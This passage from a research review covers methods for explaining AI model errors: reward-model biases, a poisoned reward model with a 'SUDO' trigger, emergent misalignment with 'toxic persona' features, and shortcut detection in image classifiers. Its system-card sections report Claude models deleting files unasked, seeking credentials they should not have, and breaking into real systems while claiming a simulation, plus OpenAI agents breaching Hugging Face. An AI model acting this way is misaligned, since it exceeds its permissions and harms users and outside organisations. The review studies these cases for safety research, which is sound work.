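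REFORM then uses the failures as training data. It selects the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier research suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. It generates a new version of each response in these pairs and adds the results to the training data with the correct ranking. It is supposed to keep only the versions that reverse the reward model's ranking, but the added pairs amount to 10% of the original data, which is the maximum of two for every selected pair. Since the search for overrated bad responses didn't always succeed, some of the added pairs may not have been real failures.

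The retrained reward models were, on average, less affected when the team padded responses or repeated or misspelled harmful words. Capitalizing those words was a slight exception. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% in one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% in the other. With 512 test pairs each, these drops could be due to chance. But the team had to retrain from scratch on the old and new pairs together. When they trained the existing reward model further on only the failures, its accuracy fell to 52%, about what guessing would give.

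Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but not their causes. The garbled refusal may have scored poorly because it was a refusal, or because of its capitals or misspellings. Changing one of these features at a time would help show which ones lowered the score.

### Judgments that change when the wording does

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks inside the model for the causes of wrong judgments. The researchers took pairs of responses that four reward models ranked correctly and made edits that were not meant to change which response was better. They paraphrased both responses, or added a warning to the better one and an endorsement to the worse one. They also tested a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences.

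On an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, the added phrases reversed 27% to 76% of correct judgments, depending on the reward model. Paraphrases reversed 31% to 53%. The paraphrases are the fairer test because a warning that a response may be misleading could influence people too.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the reward models' internal activity. For one model, a classifier that used these features distinguished the original pairs from paraphrased pairs with reversed rankings 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier that used the raw activity. But because only the reversed pairs had been paraphrased, the classifier may have partly learned to recognize paraphrasing. It was trained on paraphrases written by GPT-4o, and its accuracy fell to 73% on paraphrases written by Claude. A better comparison would include paraphrased pairs whose rankings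 stayed the same.

The team then tried two ways to restore the correct rankings. The first suppressed the 200 features whose activity had risen most after the edits. The second added to each score a correction calculated from all the features, with weights trained to fix the edited pairs and leave the others unchanged. The table shows the share of reversed judgments that each method restored in the poisoned reward model.

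| Edit | Suppressing 200 chosen features | Suppressing 200 random features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% | 26.6% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% | 92.0% |
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% | 21.3% |

The chosen features clearly mattered for the trigger word and the added phrases. For paraphrases, suppressing them worked hardly better than suppressing random ones, so there is little evidence that they caused those errors. Random suppression may have worked as often as it did because the paraphrasing stopped as soon as the ranking reversed. That would leave many pairs with nearly equal scores, so almost any change could reverse their ranking again.

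Suppressing features the team had chosen from paraphrases also lowered one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, from 83% to about 60%. The learned correction left it at 83%.

This study covers only errors that the edits caused, so we don't know whether the same features contributed to errors the reward models made before editing. One of the models had already wrongly ranked 38% of the Anthropic pairs and 72% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

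### RewardExplainer tests reasons by editing responses

A description in words can be easier to act on than a list of features. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write possible reasons why a reward model scored two responses differently, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". To test a reason, another model adds the property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The team then trained the explainer to favor reasons that pass over those that fail.

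For one reward model, 48% of the reasons passed both edits on new pairs, compared with 32% before this last stage of training and 36% for reasons written by GPT-4o. The test checks only the direction of the change, so a reason with a tiny effect can pass.

RewardExplainer explains any difference in scores, whether or not the ranking is right, so it can reveal problems that a count of wrong rankings would miss. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. A response that showed its steps and got 24 scored 4.8, while a response that gave only 4 scored 2.4. Both answers are wrong, so ranking either one first would not count as an error. But removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6, more than the gap between the two responses. The steps therefore raised the score a lot, even though they contained a mistake.

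He and colleagues also looked for general biases in RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They generated reasons for 50 pairs and used a language model to pick out those that seemed unrelated to quality. This gave six suspected biases:

- padding the response
- using formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's details
- adding side topics
- sounding certain
- giving precise ranges of uncertainty

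Some of these can be useful, since a user may need a range of uncertainty. The list therefore depends on how the language model judges quality.

To correct the biases, the team added these properties to rejected responses and trained three reward models to keep ranking those responses lower. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows the models' accuracy on two tests of resistance to superficial cues.

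| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

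On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so most of it didn't depend on knowing the biases. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data mattered more for the two weaker models. Skywork, which started out best, barely changed on either test.

### UNMASK searches for cues in the data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses statistical tests to look for spurious cues. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. For example, a pattern might be that a response has more than 300 words. UNMASK then tests which patterns are associated with a label, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the tests on held-out data.

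UNMASK also has two checks for whether a trained classifier uses a pattern. The first, an error-conditioned check, takes examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and tests whether the classifier gives that label more often than when the pattern is absent. The second edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, then measures how far the probability of the pattern's usual label falls.

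Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns, including negation words, which often occur with the label "contradiction". All ten passed the error-based check for both models, but the editing check confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so a model's errors can point to a pattern that only accompanies their real cause.

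The editing check can also miss real effects. The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the check, even though removing that pattern lowered the label's probability by 7 percentage points on average. The pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect the effect.

### Length, formatting and apologies in RewardBench 2

The pair also applied UNMASK's search separately to each of RewardBench 2's six parts, treating "preferred" and "rejected" as the labels. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no association.

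| Part | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | about 2 |
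| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

Some of these associations are strong. In the Safety part, 89% of responses with apologetic language were preferred, and the odds ratio implies that only about 24% of the others were. Refusing a prompt about personal information was even more strongly associated with being preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. In the Focus part, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter ones.

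Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model here, so these results show only which cues the data contain, although they describe them as known biases of reward models. Reward models tend to favor long responses, but the length cue here points to short ones, so a model with the usual bias would do worse on the Focus part. A model that simply favored short responses could do well there without understanding them.

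Apologies may not be entirely spurious either. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and many refusals include an apology. One could remove the apology, keep the refusal and see whether a reward model's score falls. The lack of patterns in the instruction-following part is also inconclusive, because that part might contain cues that UNMASK's short pieces of code can't express.

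### SARM makes every score traceable

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose scores are all traceable to features, whether the scores are right or wrong. It reads the activity in a middle layer of a Llama 3 model at the last token, passes it through a sparse autoencoder, and adds up the results:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Subtracting the scores of two responses gives an exact contrastive attribution:

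r(A) − r(B) = Σᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B))

If A is the worse response but scores higher, the largest positive terms identify the features that favored it.

This traceability doesn't seem to require a less accurate model. SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a conventional reward model based on Llama. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left other scores nearly unchanged.

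A feature's description can hide a shortcut that the reward model uses. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as relating to communication, privacy and ethics. The text that activated it included a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also the stock closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature raises the scores of responses just for ending politely, it could make a bad response score higher than a good one. Zhang and colleagues examined what activates the features across a whole dataset, but comparing this feature's contributions in wrong and right rankings would show whether it causes errors.

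### What the errors add

An error gives us a reason to distrust a feature. SARM can show that a polite closing raised a score, and RewardExplainer can show that adding steps did, but neither result shows whether the property should have raised it that much. When the reward model's ranking contradicts people's choice, it probably gave some property too much weight or another too little. Without such a disagreement, a person or a model has to judge which properties are irrelevant to quality, as the language model did for the six suspected biases.

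Yet none of these studies singles out the errors that reward models make on ordinary pairs. In Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, reward models misranked about a third of these pairs. REFORM starts from the pairs that the model ranks correctly with the most confidence, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also starts from correctly ranked pairs. Errors on ordinary pairs may have other causes, such as the model missing a false statement in an otherwise good response. Applying SARM's formula to these errors would be a fairly direct way to check.

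### Does correcting biases reduce reward hacking?

Higher benchmark scores don't settle this, because a benchmark contains a fixed set of responses, while a model in training can find new ones. Reducing some biases may also leave others in place or make them worse. After He and colleagues trained Skywork on targeted data, its overall accuracy on RewardHackBench rose slightly, but its accuracy on sycophantic responses fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

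Of the five teams, only Pathmanathan and Huang used corrected scores to train other models or select among their responses. They used best-of-16 sampling for selection. For training, they used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of responses, here ranked by the reward model. Another language model rated how harmful the responses were. The corrected scores led to responses that were about as safe as those from the original scores, or slightly safer, and about as readable.

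That is mildly encouraging, but it wasn't a demanding test of reward hacking. The team stopped the reinforcement learning early, and both training methods discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point. These limits reduce reward hacking even with a flawed reward model. A stronger test would train two models for much longer, one on the original scores and one on the corrected scores, while people regularly rated both models' responses. If the correction works, people's ratings of the second model should keep rising with its score for longer than their ratings of the first.

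## Can comparing harmful with acceptable responses reveal what causes the harmful ones?

Bad training examples, like a flawed reward model, can teach a language model bad behavior. In *emergent misalignment*, a language model further trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its ideas included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice didn't do this. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong advice,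 such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful response in one run and an acceptable one in the next. Because the model and prompt are the same in both runs, researchers can compare the responses to look for what favored the harmful one.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang and colleagues used an earlier approach that compares two models instead of two responses. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training and measured the activity of 2.1 million SAE features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, amplified each one in the original model, and checked whether the model began to misbehave. They kept the ten with the strongest effects. Suppressing these features also reduced misbehavior in the misaligned models.

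The most effective feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Some of these characters would give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice would strengthen them and bring out their other habits too.

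None of the nine features whose activity increased most made the final list of features that mattered most. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activity, and the other nine on the list ranked between 31st and 573rd. A feature can become more active without causing the bad behavior, because it responds to the behavior or to something that accompanies it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a search starting with the largest changes can also miss an important cause whose activity hardly changed.

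Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason for this. They proved that records of a model's normal activity don't, in general, determine what would happen if someone changed that activity. In an example they chose as an illustration, Google's Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the model's output barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%.

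### Latent attribution step by step

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method needs only the model that misbehaves. For one feature and one token of the prompt, it computes

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity at that token, and ā is its average activity over many prompts. The gradient g is the slope of the loss on a response, and the loss is low when the model assigns the response a high probability. The result, δ, estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average level, so a positive δ means that the feature made the response more likely.

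The method averages δ over the tokens of the prompt and over the tokens of the acceptable response, then subtracts the second average from the first. It then averages these differences over all the pairs. The invented example below shows three features for one pair.

| Feature | Activity above average | Slope of loss, harmful response | Slope of loss, acceptable response | δ, harmful | δ, acceptable | Difference |
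|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation | 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| English text | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Insults | 0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature for English text contributes the most to the harmful response, but it contributes just as much to the acceptable one, so it cancels out. The feature for insults has the steepest slope, so amplifying it would make the harmful response much more likely. Ranking features by slope alone would put it first, but its activity was only average, so it didn't contribute this time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe this as the difference between features that could cause a response and features that did.

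For the same reason, they recommend using responses that the model itself wrote. If another model wrote the harmful response, the model under study might never produce it, and there would be no misbehavior to explain.

A feature can also score high because it is less active than usual. Suppose a feature for cautious advice is 2 below its average, and its slope for the harmful response is +0.5. Its δ is then +1.0, because the missing caution made the harmful response more likely.

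Each feature has only one activity value in the table because the model reads the prompt before it writes either response. The method therefore finds features that made harmful responses more likely in general. It can't explain why one run produced a harmful response and the next one didn't, which was partly chance, and it leaves out features that become active only after the response begins.

### When the estimate fails

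The formula assumes that the slope stays about the same between the feature's actual activity and its average. Suppose a feature affects the output through an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. At an activity of 6, the output is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the formula predicts that reducing the activity to 0 would lower the output by 0.015. The true drop is about 0.5. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two activities, which takes more computation.

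Guo and colleagues tested estimates of this kind on four language models, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient-based estimate predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions based on how the feature's activity normally varied with the output were right in only 17% to 35% of cases, partly because they were often predictions of no change, which counted as wrong.

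The estimates were also fairly accurate when the team amplified features by as much as their highest natural activity. At five times that amount, most were off by more than half of the actual effect, so a feature's attribution is a poor predictor of the effect of very strong steering. The behaviors tested were also much simpler than giving harmful advice.

### The "provocative" feature

In their first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of responses and selected the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. Many of these features were linked to words such as "fraudulent" and "murdering". In the second case study, they used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and collected 148 pairs.

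The researchers tested each feature by steering, which meant suppressing it in the misbehaving model and amplifying it in a separate well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new responses. For comparison, they ran the same test on the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution could reduce or produce the bad behavior, and their average effect was larger.

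The same feature ranked first in both case studies. It responds most strongly to long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the words linked to it include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt". When the researchers amplified this "provocative" feature, misalignment rose by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than with any other feature they tested. The overlap surprised them because misalignment involves malice, while undue validation involves too much agreement.

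### Producing a behavior and usually causing it

The increases of 53% and 40% show that the feature can produce both behaviors. But strong amplification can push a model into a state it rarely reaches by itself, and the amplified responses here were aggressive and often used violent language. Undue validation in ordinary conversations may look quite different and have a different cause.

The attribution scores are better evidence about ordinary cases because they come from responses the model gave without steering. But the top-ranked feature may have contributed to only a minority of the harmful responses. Suppose the provocative feature adds 1.5 to the attribution difference in 20 of 100 pairs and nothing in the rest, so its average is 0.3. If four other features each add 1.0 in a different 20 pairs and nothing in the rest, their averages are 0.2. The provocative feature ranks first even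 though it had no part in 80% of the harmful responses. To measure its share, one could suppress only this feature in the misbehaving model and count how many harmful responses remain.

Such a test has its own problem, since a change can correct a mistake without reversing its cause. For example, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which is most active where the assistant's reply begins, brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. Yet many of the features that worked best as repairs had little effect when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona and similar features drive it.

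Harmful responses may also have no single usual cause. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. For example, amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) still describe the mechanism as unclear, and they propose an explanation based on superposition, the storage of many features in overlapping directions.

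### Rare behavior yields few pairs

If a model responds harmfully once in 1,000 tries, researchers need about 35,000 responses to find 35 harmful ones. A sample of 35 can easily miss a less common cause. If a feature causes 5% of the harmful responses, there is a 17% chance that it caused none of the harmful responses in 35 pairs. With 148 pairs, the chance is under 0.1%.

A small sample also makes it more likely that some of the two million features will score high by chance, so the separate steering test is important. Prompts that always lead to harmful responses provide no pairs, although they may be the ones developers most want to understand.

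Researchers also have to know which behavior to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find unknown problems from how users respond to a model. This could reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for, and developers could then sample more responses to similar prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew the behavior, could reproduce it without much sampling, and were studying the effects of a short period of training.

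### Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have begun to apply similar comparisons to misbehavior that nobody planted. In its April 2026 system card, a report on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined destructive actions that early versions of the model had taken during the company's own work, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked them to delete. Researchers cut off each record just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to do damage when it reasoned before acting.

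The team then compared the model's activity before destructive actions with its activity before harmless continuations in otherwise similar records. Before the destructive actions, directions associated with positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, were more active, while those associated with negative emotions or careful thinking were less active. Steering the model toward the positive emotions led to less deliberation and more destruction, and steering it toward the negative ones had the opposite effect. Together, the comparison and the steering results are stronger evidence than either alone. But the records were not identical, so some of the differences in activity may reflect the tasks.

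In another experiment, the model had searched for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. The researchers steered a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the search became less common whether they strengthened or weakened the feature. When they weakened it, the model didn't consider the search and approached the task normally. When they strengthened it, the model often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. Steering in only one direction might have led someone to conclude that the feature prevents the behavior (if they had only strengthened it) or causes it (if they had only weakened it).

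Comparing the model before and after training was less informative. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behavior and the change in its activity. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better because it found examples where training had rewarded very similar actions.

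### Breaking into real systems during a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were wrong. The company later investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

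In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for its actions. To test this, researchers edited the record to give clearer evidence that the system was real, then let the model continue. At one decision point, the share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way, so the stated belief alone didn't explain the action. The model gave up its original plan only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

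The model's own recent actions also seemed to matter. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%.

The evidence from the model's internal activity was weaker. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe that activity in words and were introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions suggested that they were real. The autoencoders can invent details, and Anthropic calls this evidence only weakly suggestive.

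For another model, the researchers did compare bad responses with better ones. They asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 responses, it said it would not but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed a stable internal sign of rationalization. The team found no such sign when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But at most 15 responses to this question ended that way, and if the sign were equally common in both groups, a group of 15 would contain no examples of it about half the time. The sign may also just reflect what the model was writing, which argued for carrying on.

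Outside investigators may have to rely mainly on text. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its main sources were about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. Because of the volume, METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

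Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning but found no single root cause. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehavior, according to ABC News.

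## Do explanations of errors reveal shortcuts that averaged explanations miss?

Most of the methods described so far start from an output that someone has judged wrong or harmful, so they can't find a shortcut that hasn't produced such an output yet. A researcher who has attributions for a whole test set can also average them all, or sort them into groups and look at each group.

Averaging explanations hides whatever differs between inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a network that recognizes ships. In some photos the network relied on the wheelhouse, in others on the sails or the bow. But the average of its *heatmaps*, which show how much each pixel contributed, mainly highlighted the center of the image. A cue that appears in only a few photos also fades in the average. *Aggregating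 Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead summarizes attributions within meaningful regions of the images, which exposed a shortcut that had very little effect on accuracy.

Averages are more informative when researchers know what to average over. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall. They averaged the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the wall separately. These averages showed that the networks first learned to control the ball and later focused on digging tunnels at the corners.

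### Spectral relevance analysis step by step

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) to group the explanations of many predictions, whether right or wrong. SpRAy first computes a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, then shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.

The third step measures how similar the heatmaps are. In one version, which Delzer and Bender describe, the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

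sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls toward 0 as they differ more, with σ setting how fast. Pairs that aren't near neighbors get a similarity of 0. The method collects the similarities in a matrix S and computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others.

The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are. Each group with no links to the rest adds an eigenvalue of 0, and if the groups are only weakly linked, these eigenvalues stay close to 0. Researchers sort the eigenvalues and look for a large jump. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group,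 using a few coordinates from the eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues. A person then looks at each group to see what its heatmaps highlight.

SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of photos, so it can separate two similar photos if the classifier relied on different parts of them. It can also separate correct answers that the classifier reached in different ways.

### A tag on horse photos and a border on airplane photos

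The best-known finding concerns a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique, and was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos. It was about as accurate on horses as a deep network. SpRAy sorted the classifier's heatmaps for horse photos into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner of the photo, one in upright photos and the other in wide ones.

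About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from horse photos hardly affected the deep network. The tags appeared mainly on horse photos, so they usually led to right answers, and an analysis of errors could easily have missed them.

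Researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. A second result is stronger evidence that it can find new ones. The deep network needed square images, so the software padded the borders of photos that weren't square. For airplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and SpRAy revealed that the network used it to recognize them. The team had missed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

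Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, where nobody could inspect every heatmap. They point out that methods that test a model's response to a named concept can't find a cue that nobody suspects. Naturally occurring cues are also hard to detect because they nearly always appear alongside real evidence for the class.

### Shortcuts that cause no test errors

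Suppose we test the imaginary bird classifier on 1,000 photos that all have the usual background. It gets 98% right, and in all 20 errors the background adds 0.3 to the score of the true species. Someone who studied only these errors would find blurred or half-hidden birds and conclude that the background was helping. If 30% of the photos in use have an unusual background, and the classifier gets 40% of those right, its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 81%.

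The table compares this case with two others, assuming that the background contributes +0.3 when it helps, −0.3 when it misleads, and nothing when the classifier doesn't use it.

| Use of the background in the test photos | Average contribution | Groups of heatmaps | Errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every photo, always helpful | +0.30 | One group that highlights the background | No sign of a problem |
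| In a fifth of the photos, always helpful | +0.06 | A separate group for these photos | No sign of a problem |
| In every photo, misleading in 5% | +0.27 | Perhaps a small group for the misleading photos | 30 of 49 errors involve the background |

In the first case, averaged explanations show the reliance on the background as clearly as clustering does, though someone still has to realize that it's a problem. Clustering helps most in the second case, which resembles the horse tag, and explaining errors helps only in the third.

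Delzer and Bender created conditions close to the first case. They trained classifiers on 800 images and validated them on 200, with a spurious cue that agreed with the label in 98% of each set, so the cue was misleading in four validation images. The error counts in the table are calculated from the accuracies they report. The last column averages the accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of label and cue.

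| Task and spurious cue | Validation accuracy | Validation errors | Errors where the cue misled | Average group accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 97.5% | 5 | 4 | 51.1% |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 12 | 4 | 51.3% |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0% | 16 | 2 | 72.7% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's color tint | 99.0% | 2 | 2 | 55.3% |

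Someone who looked at all five errors on the squares might notice that four had an unexpected background. Both errors on the tissue images came from the shortcut, but two errors are too few to establish a pattern. The tissue classifier seemed 99% accurate, yet it did little better than guessing on balanced data. Training errors would not have helped with three of the four classifiers, because those three got every training image right, including the 16 with a misleading cue.

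A shortcut can also go unnoticed because it raises the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people. Its high score gave no reason to look for a mistake, but its heatmaps did, because they did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a switch. A real pinball machine would stop the game after a few strong nudges.

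### Averaged heatmaps of brain scans

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) came close to comparing the three options in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same type of network on scans with and without *skull-stripping*, a common step that removes everything but the brain from a scan. They also trained it on black-and-white versions, which keep shapes but remove the texture of the brain tissue. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on 759 scans from two Austrian studies.

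| Training scans | Accuracy on test scans from the same database | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, medium threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on the original database, and removing the texture afterwards lowered it by only a few points. The average heatmaps showed that the networks relied mostly on the edge of the brain, which skull-stripping makes very sharp. On the Austrian scans, skull-stripping barely improved accuracy, and accuracy on the two black-and-white versions dropped to near chance. The team found that skull-stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in these scans relative to the original database. The much higher accuracy on the original test scans was little indication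 of this.

Averaging worked here because software had aligned every scan to a standard brain, so a given point in the heatmaps represents roughly the same part of the brain in every person. In photos of ships, by contrast, the center might show a sail in one and a wheelhouse in another.

It's debatable whether the brain's outline is a spurious cue. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline contains real information about the disease. The team objects that preprocessing led the networks to rely on volume and overlook subtler changes in the tissue. The poor results on the Austrian scans make this reliance on volume a practical problem even if the outline isn't a spurious cue.

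Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps with SpRAy. For one version of the scans that included the skull, they found a group in which the network partly relied on the skull itself, an unexpected basis for diagnosing Alzheimer's. For two other versions, they clustered the errors separately. Healthy people whom the network misdiagnosed from ordinary skull-stripped scans formed two groups, one with more relevance in the temporal lobes and the other with more in the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Every other combination of error type and scan version formed a single group. The team describes the patterns as similar to those for all test images, so the errors didn't clearly reveal a new shortcut. But there were few errors to cluster, since an accuracy of 82% on about 300 test scans implies fewer than 30 errors of each type.

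### Finding and fixing shortcuts in small datasets

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy identifies images that contain a cue. They used nine versions of five datasets and obtained usable labels for all groups in only five of the nine versions. The labels were almost perfect for the squares. For the smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have contained ten, and only 20% of them belonged there. Neither version of the blond-hair data gave usable labels, perhaps because gender involves many visual features.

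These results also depended on a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many settings, including attributions from different layers, and doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same groups. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) objects that clustering heatmaps gives no statistical test of whether a pattern holds across the dataset. It proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance, and testing how these rankings differ between models.

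SpRAy may have found real shortcuts in some cases where it appeared to fail. In the tissue images, it grouped together images that contained a black bar, which by chance appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background color. The researchers had no labels to check whether the classifiers used these cues.

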